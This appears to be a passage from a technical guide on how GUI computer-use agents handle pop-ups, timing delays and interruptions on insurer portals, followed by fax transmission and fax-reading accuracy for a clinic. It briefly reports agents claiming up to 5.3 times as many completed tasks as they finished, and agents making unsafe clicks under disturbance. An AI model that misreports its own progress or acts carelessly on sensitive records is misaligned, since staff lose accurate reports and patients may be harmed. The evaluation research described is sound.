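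The clinic's harness could do this counting instead of the model, and stop the agent after a few identical actions that leave the page unchanged. On a real portal, where far fewer than 35% of clicks fail, even three such actions would be suspicious.

An agent can't get past some obstacles on its own. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine disturbances to OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. The agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B kept trying to work when it had no network connection and when it reached a login check without the password. If an insurer's portal sends a login code to a staff member's phone, the only useful thing the agent can do is ask that person for it.

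Agents also became worse at judging whether they had finished. With the double click in place, they claimed to have completed up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had.

### Results with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Wu and colleagues tested more recent models in RealGUINoise, which has 207 tasks. Of these, 172 use saved copies of real websites such as Google, the BBC and Amazon, and 35 use Android apps. They added 42 kinds of disturbance to the tasks and tested seven agent frameworks, the programs that surround the model. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six on GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted each task three times with the disturbance and three times without, taking at most ten steps per attempt. GPT-5.5 then judged the recordings. In a pilot study, its verdicts matched those of human judges 94% of the time on task completion and 97% on safety.

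All seven frameworks completed fewer tasks with the disturbance. Their relative loss is $(p_c - p_n)/p_c$, where $p_c$ is the score without the disturbance and $p_n$ is the score with it.

| Type of disturbance | Examples | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Slow loading, sudden redirects, incoming calls | 35.3% |
| Logical | Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | CAPTCHAs, menus that open only when the pointer is over them | 23.1% |
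| Visual | Tiny text, cookie banners, poor contrast | 16.0% |

The averages cover losses that ranged from almost none for blurred, grey pages to 100% for incoming calls and pages embedded within other pages. This order fits the StressWeb results, in which agents also coped better with a messy page than with one that responded in an unfamiliar way.

The effect of disturbances varied widely by framework. Among the five frameworks that worked on websites, OpenManus's score fell by 13.8% and WebVoyager's by 42.9%, although both ran on GPT-5.5. The best performer, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. On Android, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent both completed 40.0% of tasks without disturbances, but with them Mobile-Agent-E completed 25.7% and AppAgent 8.6%. That is nine tasks against three out of 35, so the size of the gap may change in a larger test.

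Reading the page code didn't reliably protect agents from visual disturbances. Performance fell 41.4% for Browser-Use, which receives both page code and screenshots, but only 6.6% for Claude Computer Use, which works from screenshots alone. In ComponentBench, by contrast, the accessibility tree almost entirely protected agents from clutter. Wu and colleagues suggest that structured input helps only while it matches what is on the screen. For example, the code may still list a "Submit" button that a pop-up now covers. Browser-Use and Claude Computer Use differ in many other ways, and the researchers treat the comparison between them as exploratory.

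#### Why Pass@3 flatters the agents

These completion scores are Pass@3, which counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds, so they can be far higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt has a Pass@3 of $1-(1-p)^3$. Self-Operating Computer's 71.4% under disturbance then corresponds to $p \approx 34\%$, which gives it only about a 4% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its score of 85.6% without disturbances corresponds to $p \approx 48\%$. On this estimate, disturbances reduce its success rate per attempt by 28% but its Pass@3 by only 16.6%, so Pass@3 makes the agent look more robust as well as more successful.

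Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate. With a Pass@3 of 71.4%, the share of attempts that succeeded could be anywhere from 24%, if each completed task succeeded once in three attempts, to 71%, if each succeeded all three times.

The ten-step limit, by contrast, can make agents look less capable than they are. In one example, an agent looking for a white dress in an online shop clicked a deceptive banner and landed on the wrong page. It tried searching the page's source code, gave up, returned to the shop and entered the correct search, but then ran out of steps. It might have finished with a few more.

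#### What the safety score counts

Wu and colleagues also measured the share of runs without any unsafe action or consequence. For Claude Computer Use, it fell from 98.6% to 78.6% under disturbance, the largest drop among the website agents. AppAgent's share fell from 100% to 54.3%.

These figures don't mean that Claude Computer Use would cause harm in one run out of five, because reaching a page that merely stands in for a harmful outcome can count as a safety failure. Some disturbances lead to this page, which reads "You are hijacked". In one published example, an agent typed its query into a fake search box, landed on that page and went back without doing anything dangerous. But the score suggests that disturbances make agents click on things they should leave alone. On the insurer's portal, a stray click could withdraw a request or open another patient's record.

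### Returning to the task after an interruption

Pop-ups are often easy to dismiss because many have a "Close" button. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested interruptions without one, such as battery warnings, permission requests and crashes, on 152 tasks in eight Android apps. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 80.3% without interruptions to 68.4% with them, and GPT-4o's fell from 69.1% to 60.5%.

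When a dialog offered a choice such as "Install now" or "Close", agents typically closed it. The researchers then removed the option to close it, so that an agent had to go through the installation and find its way back. Of the tasks it could complete without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96.2% when it could close the dialog and 41.3% when it couldn't. AgentCPM-GUI-8B dropped from 82.4% to 9.3%. Both are small models, and all the models in the study are now old. But portals do have dialogs that can't be closed, such as a compulsory password change or new terms of use that every user must accept. The clinic may not want an agent to accept legal terms, so this is a good point to involve a person.

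An agent can also return to the right page and still make a mistake there. In one D-GARA run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had entered a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without typing the term again. Its history recorded the term as entered, but the box now contained the app's own suggestion. The same could happen with the MRI request if the session expired. The agent might log in again, return to a form that had been reset to its default values, and submit it because its history lists every field as filled in. Rereading all the fields just before submission would catch this.

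Sun and colleagues saw a related error. When something outside their control closed a window or opened a menu, agents often treated the change as the result of their own last action. Some then followed the new menu instead of returning to the task.

### Training agents to recover

Sun and colleagues tried to fix these problems with a second model, called an onlooker. Before the task starts, it checks the screen for faults such as a missing network connection. During the task, it writes a short description of each change on the screen, so the agent's history includes events the agent didn't cause. They also trained the agent in disturbed environments. Together, these measures raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate with pop-ups from 10.3% to 21.5%, and with login checks from 10.5% to about 20%.

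The clinic would probably see smaller gains than these. The 128 training tasks came from the benchmark itself, and the onlooker can ask for a faulty environment to be set up again, whereas a clinic can't ask an insurer to restart its portal.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on mistakes that agents make themselves, such as clicking the wrong item or pursuing the wrong subgoal. Experts examined about 1,500 failed runs and marked the step where each went wrong. The researchers turned these into 1,216 tests. Each test replays a failed run up to and including the mistake, continues for up to five more steps, and then hands control to the agent under test.

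Recovery became harder as more steps passed after the mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 16.5% to 11.2%, and it recognised the mistake on taking over in only about a third of the tests. An agent that overlooks an expired session for five pages is therefore less likely to recover than one that notices on the next page.

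To train agents for such situations, Bu and colleagues developed a method called RoTS, which collects examples of mistakes and recoveries:

1. An agent attempts a task four times from the same starting point.
2. In the successful attempts, the method looks for points where the agent's next action is likely to be wrong, and has the agent continue from there again. This uncovers new kinds of mistake.
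3. In the failed attempts, a model locates the probable mistake and writes advice based on what happened in similar attempts. An agent then resumes from that point with the advice.
4. Other models remove incorrect steps before the examples go into training.

The researchers used this on 20,000 tasks and trained two models on 800,000 of the resulting steps, a tenth of which showed an agent noticing and correcting a problem. The larger model, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks on average and 33.8% in all four of its runs. The figures for OpenCUA-32B, a similarly sized model trained on human recordings, were 34.1% and 15.5%. RoTS-32B's score therefore fell by a much smaller proportion when all four runs had to succeed.

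Part of that advantage could come from having more or better training data. A smaller experiment controls for the amount of data by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps each time. With ordinary human recordings, the model completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks. Replacing a tenth of the data with examples of people correcting their own errors raised this to 16.1%, and using corrections of agents' errors instead raised it to 18.8%. People and agents make different mistakes, and agents seem to learn more from corrections of mistakes that agents make.

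Adding more correction examples didn't always help. In another experiment with the same amount of data, success peaked at 21.4% when corrections made up a tenth of the training steps. At three tenths, it dropped to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. RoTS models sometimes wasted steps rechecking their work, which on a portal might lead an agent to repeat a valid submission.

### Are the disturbances realistic?

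If a third of all clicks failed on a portal, its users would soon go back to the telephone. At that rate, a task of seven actions would run without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 93% if 1% of clicks failed. Websites also rarely require a double click, and fake search boxes are more of a problem on sites that carry advertising than on an insurer's portal. Bai and colleagues describe their disturbances as "controlled abstractions". Chen and colleagues state that their mix of interruptions reflects how often each type occurs in real use, but they give no supporting data. None of these benchmarks measured how often unexpected states occur on live business portals.

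The scores under disturbance are therefore poor forecasts of average performance. If a share $q$ of sessions includes a disturbance, the overall success rate is

$$S = (1-q)\,S_{\text{clean}} + q\,S_{\text{disturbed}}.$$

GPT-5.2's checkpoint score is 55.5% without pop-ups and 39.8% with them. If pop-ups appeared in 5% of sessions, its average would fall by only 0.8 points, to 54.7%. The clinic could estimate $q$, the share of sessions with pop-ups, for its own portals from the agent's logs.

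The objection matters less for what the tests show about behaviour. An agent that fails to reread a form after an expired session will make that mistake whether sessions expire daily or once a year. Agents also got stuck without any disturbances, repeating identical actions in more than half of the clean StressWeb runs. People passed every checkpoint in all seven settings with only a few extra steps, so the disturbances didn't make the tasks unreasonably hard.

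Real conditions can also be worse than the tests. Bai and colleagues applied one disturbance at a time, whereas an overloaded portal may load slowly, fail to register clicks and log users out in the same hour. These problems tend to affect many requests at once. A monthly failure rate of 5% might come from a single day on which nearly every request failed, and a clinic would have to plan for that day rather than for the average.

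Bu and colleagues argue that disturbances designed by people leave out much of what goes wrong. In the failed runs they studied, many errors came from poor planning or from misjudging how much of the task was done, and agents recovered from these less often than from misplaced clicks. A clinic that tested its agent only with pop-ups and expired sessions would learn little about whether the agent would notice, halfway through a form, that it had opened the wrong patient's record.

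## Screens that change while the agent is deciding

An agent that works from screenshots always acts on a past state of the screen, because the model takes several seconds to choose an action after each screenshot. Suppose the clinic's agent decides to press "Submit" on the MRI request, but meanwhile a maintenance notice loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down. The agent clicks where "Submit" was in the screenshot and instead presses the control that used to be above it.

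Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. Timing problems caused the largest losses in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

### Four events and four failures

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, describe each step by four events. *Environment change* is the moment when something relevant to the task changes. *Observation* is when a new picture of the screen becomes available to the agent's controlling program. *Commitment* is when the program can no longer alter the chosen action, and *receipt* is when the application receives it. Depending on how these events fall, a step can fail in four ways:

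| Failure | What happens | Example on the insurer's portal | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Evidence disappears before the agent observes it | "Upload failed" appears briefly between two screenshots | Watching the screen between steps |
| Stale | The agent uses an old observation although a newer one is available | A new entry moves the patient list down a row, and the agent clicks the old row | Checking the action against the newest observation |
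| Invalidated | The action is right at commitment but wrong at receipt | A notice moves "Submit" just after the harness sends the click | Delivering the action faster |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The "Stay logged in?" prompt closes before the click arrives | Deciding or delivering sooner |

Response time alone isn't enough to distinguish these failures. In two of Chen and Wang's runs, an agent tried to click a notification and failed, with 400 milliseconds between the observation and the receipt of the click. In the first run, the notification vanished after the agent committed to the click, so faster delivery might have saved it. In the second, the notification vanished before the agent committed, but the latest observation still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent one.

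### Keeping, updating or reconsidering an action

Chen and Wang built a test environment, ChronotopeGym, that runs the same task under three conditions. In *Paused*, nothing changes until the agent acts. In *Replay*, the agent receives a changing series of pictures, but an action still counts if it was valid for the first picture. In *Live*, the pictures change in the same way, but an action must be valid when it arrives. If an agent does well in Replay and badly in Live, it can cope with the changing pictures, but its actions are out of date when they arrive.

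One agent, which plans an action and then locates its target in a separate step, fell from 96% success in Replay to 29% in Live. Chen and Wang don't name the model or time limit behind this comparison. In another comparison, Qwen3.8-27B clicked a disappearing notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted four. Its clicks on a slowly moving balloon met the deadline, but its success rate fell from 100% to 0% because it clicked where the balloon had been.

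The researchers then repeated the balloon task with the same model call and timing, changing only which observation the click position came from. Using the latest observation instead of the first raised the success rate from 0% to 100% at speeds of 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second.

Their controller, Chronotope, applies this idea. It keeps observing the screen while the model decides, then compares the proposed action with the newest observation. If the action is still right, Chronotope keeps it. If only a position or a typed value is out of date, Chronotope updates that detail. If the action itself no longer makes sense, it asks the model to decide again. The table compares the three responses for Qwen3.8-27B, in successes out of 100 trials:

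| What changes | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushes a button down | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

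Calling the model a second time can turn a success into a failure, because the target keeps moving while the agent waits. The second call more than doubled the response time, so a balloon moving at 2 pixels per second drifted at least as far during two calls as one moving at 4 pixels per second did during one. Updating took about a thousandth of a second.

However, updating the position of a click helps only if the action is still right. In another task, a trading signal switched from "buy" to "sell" while the agent was deciding, and moving the click could not correct the order. Similarly, if the insurer's portal displays "This patient's coverage has ended" above the form, the agent shouldn't simply click the "Submit" button in its new position.

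Chronotope also reduced total response time by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, an existing agent framework, mainly because the model wrote much less text before acting. With an eight-second limit and the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. But Chen and Wang wrote Chronotope's update rules for these particular tasks, so a clinic couldn't expect the same results on an insurer's portal.

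### From moving balloons to office portals

Chen and Wang chose their tasks to represent kinds of change rather than kinds of software, and some resemble portal work more than others. Banners that displace buttons and login codes that expire are ordinary on insurers' portals, but clicking a balloon is not part of the work. Continuous movement is rare on portals, and most pages change once and then stay as they are. In trials with this type of change, asking the model again worked 98% or 99% of the time, so a clinic can probably rely on this simple method and do without a special controller.

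The time limits on portals are also less severe than in many of the tests. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists documented limits from existing software and standards. Brief on-screen messages typically last 2 to 10 seconds. Web accessibility guidelines give users at least 20 seconds to extend a session, one-time codes commonly change every 30 seconds, and one login service allows 60 seconds to approve a request on a phone. Dong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary agent is fast enough for limits of ten seconds or more, but their own model responded in under a second. An agent that takes 13 seconds per step and needs two steps to answer a session prompt would miss a 20-second limit. The harness could instead automatically click "Stay logged in" whenever that prompt appears.

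Brief messages are the bigger problem. If an agent takes a screenshot every six seconds, it has a one-in-three chance of missing a message that appears at a random moment and lasts four seconds. On a portal, the message might be the only sign that an upload failed.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, tested agents that kept watching and listening between steps. On 100 browser tasks with moving or spoken content, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 38% to 82% and GPT-5.4's from 37% to 57%. A clinic would probably gain less, because many of the tasks involved speech and 19 of Claude's 44 extra points came from better-organised input, including a list of the page's controls, rather than from watching or listening. Sending more images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points. A clinic's harness may only need to record any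 message that appears between steps and give the model its text.

### Estimating the risk

A simple formula gives a sense of how often an agent acts on an outdated screen. If relevant changes arrive at an average rate $r$, and the gap between looking and acting is $t$, the chance of at least one change during the gap is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}.$$

With one relevant change a minute and a six-second gap, $rt = 6/60 = 0.1$ and $P$ is about 10%. The risk accumulates over a task, but it falls quickly if changes are rarer:

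| Average rate of relevant changes | Chance per step | Chance of at least one in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 9.5% | 86% |
| One every ten minutes | 1.0% | 18% |
| One an hour | 0.17% | 3.3% |

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant average rate, that the agent always takes the same time between looking at the screen and acting, and that it doesn't look again before acting. A change counts as relevant only if it would make the next action wrong, so a clock updating in the corner of the screen doesn't count.

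*OSWorld-Gold*, a study of how long agents take, found that late steps in a task can take three times as long as early ones. At one screen change a minute, tripling the gap to 18 seconds raises the risk to 26%. Agent S3 spent about 27 seconds per turn on model calls in Chen and Wang's multi-step tests, and a gap that long would raise the risk to 36%.

Changes on real pages also tend to cluster while the page is loading, so a screenshot taken right after a click is riskier than the formula implies, and one taken after the page has settled is safer. The rate of one change a minute is only an illustration. A clinic could estimate its own rate by recording the portal between steps and counting the changes that would have spoiled the next action.

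### Can models tell what has changed?

Looking at the screen again helps only if the agent can interpret what changed. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, tested this with recordings of people doing office work on Linux computers. They gave eight models two kinds of problem, allowed up to three tries at each, and kept the best result.

In the first, the model had to put three shuffled screenshots from a task in order. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 65.1% correct. In some sets, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the model had to exclude it before ordering the other two. Claude Opus 4.8 found the stray screenshot in 97.1% of these sets but got the complete answer right in only 51.4%. When it found the stray, it ordered the other two correctly about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The screenshots could be minutes apart, so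 this is harder than comparing the screen before and after one click.

The second kind of problem was closer to that. The model saw two screenshots, taken just before and just after an action, and had to name the action. The researchers scored this with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most examples of an action and rarely reports that action by mistake. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks and 0.95 for typed text, but about 0.76 for drags, 0.70 for scrolling and 0.66 for keyboard commands. Reviewers had removed ambiguous screenshot pairs, so everyday screens may be harder.

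Pillai and colleagues note that a saved and an unsaved file may differ by a single character in the title bar. On a portal, a draft and a submitted request may likewise differ by one word. Describing the difference for the model may help. The agent in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) receives two screenshots and a written list of the visual changes between them. Its instructions are to trust the list if it conflicts with the screenshots, so an error in the list could mislead the agent.

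### Waiting for a condition and looking again

Many agents lack basic timing checks. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents. They found that 33% of the agents ran some actions without checking that the interface was ready. In 20%, the feedback to the model did not match the current screen, for instance because a tool reported success too early.

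A fixed delay, such as three seconds after every click, is a common but weak precaution because it wastes time when the portal is fast and fails when it is slow. It is better for the agent to wait until a specific condition holds. After uploading the doctor's notes, for example, the agent could wait up to 60 seconds for either the file's name to appear in the list of attachments or an error message to appear. Checking that the list contains "knee-notes.pdf" is more reliable than checking that the loading symbol has gone, because an error page could also lack the symbol but would not list the file.

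The agent also needs a way to record that it doesn't know the result yet. The checking step in *EchoPath* (2026) classifies each action as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. "Pending" means the screen still seems to be settling and nothing is clearly wrong. This lets an agent wait for a slow upload instead of treating it as a failure and uploading the file again.

The harness should check the screen again before an action that is hard to undo, such as submitting or withdrawing a request. Xu tested a program that takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It checks a small square around the target and then the rest of the screen, and cancels the click if either has changed too much. The check took less than a tenth of a second. By the formula above, if the screen changes once a minute, cutting the gap from six seconds to 0.1 seconds reduces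 the risk from about 10% to 0.17%.

The program raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. The program also cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels, so a rotating banner could block every submission unless the clinic excludes it from the comparison. After a cancelled click, the agent should take a new screenshot and decide again rather than repeat the old click.

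Xu's check missed nearly all changes that left no visible trace. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that outdated actions were a widespread problem among ten browser agents. They proposed also monitoring the page's code and layout, which can reveal some changes that a screenshot can't. Neither method will detect a change that exists only on the insurer's server, such as an expired session.

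## Sending and reading faxes

After submitting the MRI request on the portal, the clinic's agent still has to fax the doctor's notes. It gives the fax software a file and a telephone number and gets back a short status, such as "delivered" or "line busy". Unlike the portal, the fax software doesn't show the agent a page it can reread.

### How a fax call works

Fax machines follow a procedure called T.30, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes as *Procedures for document facsimile transmission in the general switched telephone network* (2005). When the clinic sends its notes, the call has six steps:

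1. *Dialling.* The clinic's machine dials and sends a short beep every three seconds. The insurer's machine answers with a steady, higher tone.
2. *Agreeing on settings.* The insurer's machine lists its capabilities, such as the speeds and resolutions it supports. The clinic's machine replies with the settings it will use.
3. *Testing the line.* The clinic's machine sends 1.5 seconds of zeros. If they arrive in good condition, the insurer's machine signals that it is ready. If not, it asks for another test.
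4. *Sending a page.* The clinic's machine transmits the image.
5. *Confirming the page.* The clinic's machine signals the end of the page and whether more will follow. The insurer's machine replies with a message confirmation (MCF) or a signal that the page was unsatisfactory.
6. *Hanging up.* After the last confirmation, the clinic's machine ends the call.

Part of the route may now run over the internet. A second ITU standard, T.38 (*Procedures for real-time Group 3 facsimile communication over IP networks*), covers such calls. The two machines still exchange the signals above in real time, so the confirmation comes from the insurer's end.

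Other internet fax services use "store and forward", which *Terminology and Goals for Internet Fax* (Masinter, 1999) describes as saving the whole document at an intermediate point before passing it on. An early "accepted" status from such a service may mean only that the service has the file.

### What the confirmation proves

A message confirmation means that a machine received a complete page in satisfactory condition. It originally implied that the page had reached the output tray, according to Masinter, but later machines store pages in memory and confirm them whether or not anyone has printed or viewed them.

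The confirmation also doesn't prove that the right office received the page. If the agent dials a law firm by mistake, the firm's fax machine will confirm every page. T.30 has an optional signal in which the receiving machine sends its own telephone number. Comparing that number with the insurer's would expose a dialling mistake, but not an outdated number in the clinic's own directory.

Several common failures therefore produce a successful status:

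| What goes wrong | Status the agent sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The line is busy or nobody answers | Failed | The status itself |
| The call drops after page 3 of 6 | Usually failed | Comparing pages confirmed with pages prepared |
| The number belongs to someone else | Delivered | Checking the number against the insurer's current instructions |
| A page was missing from the file | Delivered | Checking the file against a list of required documents |
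| The file contains another patient's notes | Delivered | Reading the name and birth date on every page before sending |
| The insurer files the notes under the wrong patient | Delivered | Seeing the notes attached to the request on the insurer's portal |

### How often faxes fail to arrive

Tian, Wierts and colleagues measured delivery failures in Ontario, Canada, where they connected an electronic referral system to the fax machines of 224 medical practices. In *A Unique Way to Axe the Fax Through Using Business Automation Workflow* (2025), they report what happened on each of 2,712 attempts to deliver 1,706 faxes between May 2022 and March 2023:

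| Result of the attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 62.3% |
| Line busy | 14.0% |
| Unexpected disconnection | 8.3% |
| Invalid or missing number | 6.7% |
| No answer | 5.5% |
| Other errors | 3.1% |

The "invalid number" status was misleading because the numbers did exist. An agent that responded by deleting a number from the clinic's directory could make the problem worse.

More than a third of attempts failed, but automatic retries, usually every 30 minutes, delivered 97.2% of the faxes without anyone having to resend them. In the next nine months, the failure rate fell to 9.9%. The fax service had begun making up to five attempts of its own before reporting a failure, so the researchers' system no longer counted most of the busy signals, and the lower rate is not evidence that the lines improved. In both periods, about 1% of faxes never arrived.

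If each attempt had failed independently 37.7% of the time, ten retries would have left only about two faxes in 100,000 undelivered. The remaining failures probably came from lasting problems with particular numbers, which more retries wouldn't fix. Most recipients were independent specialists. A large insurer with many lines may be busy less often.

Delivery didn't guarantee acceptance either. The practices declined 158 of the 4,504 referrals, or 3.5%.

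### What goes into the packet

A fax line won't reject an incomplete request, so the clinic has to check the contents itself, especially if an AI model writes the covering letter. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write letters for 45 invented patients. The models received each patient's diagnosis, history and proposed treatment, but not the insurer's criteria.

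The letters were clinically strong. On a 12-point scale covering matters such as accuracy, medical argument and past treatments, all three models averaged above 97%. However, many letters lacked administrative details that insurers' systems often need:

| Letters that included | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billing code for the treatment | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| The place of treatment | 0% | 27% | 16% |
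| The period the approval should cover | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| A follow-up plan | 7% | 27% | 9% |

Even these figures may overstate the models' performance. The prompt contained no billing codes, so any codes in the letters must have come from the models' training. The researchers checked whether a code was present, not whether it was correct. They found no invented clinical facts, but checked only five of the 135 letters in detail for them.

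One of the few cases in which all three models lost marks resembles the MRI request. A patient needed injections for arthritis in both knees, and the insurer wanted proof that physiotherapy and steroid injections had failed. The models included this history in their letters but didn't say that it met the insurer's requirement. The clinic's letter for the MRI should state that six weeks of physiotherapy failed and that this satisfies the insurer's rule.

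No insurer judged the letters, so the study doesn't show how many would have led to approval. Newer models may also supply more billing codes, but a model can't supply the location of the scan unless it's given that information. Awan and Raza recommend taking such details from the clinic's existing systems and adding them to the model's text. The clinic's software could also block any packet with an empty field, as a portal form would.

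### Reading an incoming fax

The clinic also receives faxes. Suppose a physiotherapy practice sends it 12 pages about two patients. The agent has to do four things with the pages.

The T.30 fax standard has a signal that can mark the boundary between documents sent in one call, and *Implementing ITU T.30*, a guide from the HylaFAX software project, recommends using it. But if a receptionist feeds two patients' notes through the machine as one stack, they arrive as a single document. The agent then has to find the boundary from the pages, for example from a new name or a line reading "page 1 of 5".

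An agent that reads faxes has to classify each document, because a treatment note belongs in the patient's record and an invoice goes to the billing office. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence System to Optimize Clinician Review* reports a 2021 test in which software put 74.3% of 136 pages of referral records in the right category. Labelling every page "note" would have scored 50%.

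The agent needs to extract the patient's name, birth date and insurance number, and the dates of treatment. A fixed rule such as "the insurance number is at the top right" soon fails because each practice may have its own form (*Document Understanding for Healthcare Referrals*, 2023).

To match a fax to a patient, the agent compares the extracted details with the clinic's records. If no patient matches, the sender may have dialled the wrong clinic, and the agent should pass the fax to a member of staff rather than file it under the closest name.

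Older systems first convert the fax image to text with optical character recognition (OCR), while many current models read the image directly. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent at a Japanese university hospital that uses such a model. Its instructions require it to distinguish print, handwriting, tick boxes, seals and blank fields, and forbid it to replace an unclear number or date with a plausible one. The second rule is especially important because a guessed insurance number looks as valid in the record as a correct one.

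### How accurately models read poor pages

Very few published figures measure how well current models read real faxes. The fax service in HealthAdminBench is simulated. *ExtractBench* (2026) includes 38 documents in both clean and degraded versions, and one of several kinds of damage imitates how a fax reduces a page to pure black and white. Most other evidence comes from pages that researchers blurred, tilted or recaptured.

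Low resolution is one reason faxed digits can be misread. A standard fax has 3.85 lines per millimetre vertically, or about 98 per inch, and "fine" mode has twice as many. A 3 is easier to tell from an 8 in fine mode because a digit 2 millimetres tall gets about 15 rows of dots, compared with about eight in standard mode.

*VAREX* (2026) tested how well models extract data from US government forms when the resolution drops from 200 to 50 dots per inch. Gemini models lost only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o lost 29, and open models with 8 to 17 billion parameters lost 38 to 40. Losses on faxes might be smaller, because a standard fax has a higher resolution than 50 dots per inch. They might also be larger, because the test forms had no handwriting and no smudges or other scanning faults.

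Tilted pages are also difficult. In *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), the reading model GLM-OCR scored 85.4 out of 100 on tilted pages and between 90.7 and 92.7 on pages with four other kinds of distortion. Newer models lose less accuracy on poor images. According to the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (October 2026), OvisOCR3 scored 7.8 points lower on recaptured pages than on clean ones, while its predecessor scored 15.0 points lower.

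A clinic can't choose a model by its score on clean pages alone. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 models and found that those with higher accuracy on clean images weren't necessarily more robust. Accuracy also fell much more on tables and charts than on ordinary documents, which is a concern for faxed lists of treatment dates.

Tests on artificially damaged documents can make a system look much better than it is. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a system that answers questions about documents scored 82.5% on clean files and 75.6% on simulated scans, but got only 17.6% of the answers right on genuine scans. The genuine documents were longer as well as dirtier, so scan quality doesn't explain the whole gap. They also contained identifiers that the model couldn't work out from context. Insurance numbers pose the same problem, because the rest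 of the page may not indicate what a smudged digit was, whereas a model can restore a smudged letter in a word like "physiotherapy".

### One wrong digit

Even very accurate reading produces many wrong numbers. If a model reads each character correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads a ten-character insurance number correctly is

$$0.995^{10} \approx 0.951.$$

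About one in 20 numbers will contain a mistake, or about one in 100 if accuracy per character is 99.9%. On real faxes, errors tend to cluster on bad pages, so the error rate will be below this average on a clear fax and above it on a smudged one.

A check digit can catch many of these mistakes. US doctors and other care providers have a ten-digit National Provider Identifier (NPI), whose last digit follows from the other nine. Stedi's *National Provider Identifier (NPI)* gives an example that starts with 123456789:

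1. Double every other digit, starting from the right. The digits 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 become 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2.
2. Add up the individual digits of these results: $1+8+1+4+1+0+6+2 = 23$.
3. Add the digits that were not doubled: $8+6+4+2 = 20$.
4. Add 24, a constant that stands for a prefix used in the calculation. The total is 67.
5. Choose the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. Here it is 3, so the full number is 1234567893.

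If the agent misreads the 5 as a 6, the total becomes 69 and the check digit should be 1. The number on the page ends in 3, so the agent can detect the error.

The NPI checksum catches every single-digit error and nearly all swaps of neighbouring digits, as Cook explains in *National Provider Identifier (NPI) and its checksum*. The exception is a swap of 0 and 9. If several digits are wrong, about one misreading in ten will pass by chance. If each digit is read with 99.5% accuracy and errors are independent, the check would reduce undetected mistakes from about one number in 20 to about one in 9,000.

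The check doesn't show which digit is wrong. Changing any one of the ten digits to a suitable value can make the number pass, so an agent that adjusts the number until it passes will probably produce a valid number for the wrong provider. The agent should instead reread the page or look up the provider by name.

A number can also pass validation without belonging to anyone. According to its comments, a validation program published by the software company SAS checks only the number's form. Stedi sometimes also checks that the number exists in the national database, but neither check would catch the doctor's number entered in the field for the imaging centre's number.

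Many other codes have no check digit. The billing code for an MRI of a knee is 73721 without contrast dye and 73722 with it, so misreading the last digit can produce a valid request for a different scan. Insurers choose their own formats for member numbers, so the agent can't assume that these have a check digit. It can compare the number with the one in the patient's record, provided it has found the right patient.

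### Matching the patient and updating the record

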